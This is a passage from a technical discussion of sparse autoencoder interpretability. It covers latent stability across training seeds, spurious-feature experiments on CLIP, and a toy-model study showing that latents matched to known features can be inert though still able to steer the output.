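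Instability of single latents matters most for claims such as "this latent makes CLIP confuse cranes with building machinery", and less for ablations of large groups. According to Li, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces spanned by groups of latents recur across seeds even where single latents don't. An experimenter could test this for spurious features without matching any latents, by repeating the whole procedure, including the selection, with SAEs from several seeds and reporting the accuracy of each group for every seed.

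The CelebA results of Joseph and colleagues come closest to such a test. All five of their dictionaries showed the small gain, so it probably doesn't depend on one training run. The strict Waterbirds gain came from a single dictionary, so it lacks this support.

### Latents that match a known feature but never activate

The true features of a real encoder are unknown, so agreement between two SAEs can't show whether either one is right. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy model whose features are known. It compresses a list of 32 numbers, most of them zero, into 8 numbers and then reconstructs the list. Each input number counts as a feature, and the model's weights give the exact direction that represents it. The model dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22.

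Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8 numbers and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring the sign. By the usual standard, a feature is recovered if the similarity is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times, ablated the matched latent and measured how much the feature's reconstruction fell compared with the others. In a second test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent. A latent counts as inert if it was never active in the 500 presentations, since ablating it then changes nothing.

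In a well-trained SAE with 4 active latents, all 22 features passed the similarity standard, but 2 of the matched latents (9%) were inert, both with similarities above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) were inert. The abstract describes these 17 as having passed the standard, but the paper identifies only one that did, with a similarity of 0.92, and reports that only about 11% of features passed in that SAE. The 77% is therefore the share of inert latents among all the closest matches, whether or not they passed the standard.

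When Bal repeated the training with the same settings and a fully reproducible procedure, the good SAE again had 2 inert latents among 22. The poor SAE now recovered 18 features, 3 of them with inert latents. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that ended at different weights. A count from a single training run of a poor SAE is unreliable.

The inert matches in the good SAE arose because the toy model represented two features with opposite directions, v and −v, to save space. The SAE learned one latent for the line they share, and because activations can't be negative, that latent was active only for the first feature. Ablating it removed only the first feature. But setting it to a negative value produced the second feature, and its effect on that feature was 310 times its average effect on the others. A latent can therefore steer the output towards a feature even if it can't be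 used to detect or remove that feature.

Most of the CLIP experiments choose latents by their activation on pictures that contain the feature, so they can't select a latent that is always off. That can happen when researchers choose latents by direction, such as by similarity to a text vector or to another latent, as in the second step of the text-removal experiment by Joseph and colleagues. An inert latent in the selected set does no harm itself, but it may lead the experimenter to conclude wrongly that CLIP doesn't use the feature. Projection avoids this problem because it works for either sign.

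The toy model is far simpler than CLIP, and Bal presented features one at a time, whereas a photograph activates many at once. A small check on GPT-2 used 83 hand-written concepts and a lower similarity standard of 0.5, because the true directions are unknown. Seven concepts met this standard, and one of the seven matched latents was inert. Ablating the seven latents typically affected the target concept only 1.6 times as much as the other concepts. With so few cases, the check mainly shows that a matched latent can also be inert in a real model. A single run of the encoder and the SAE is enough to check whether a chosen latent is active on pictures with the feature.
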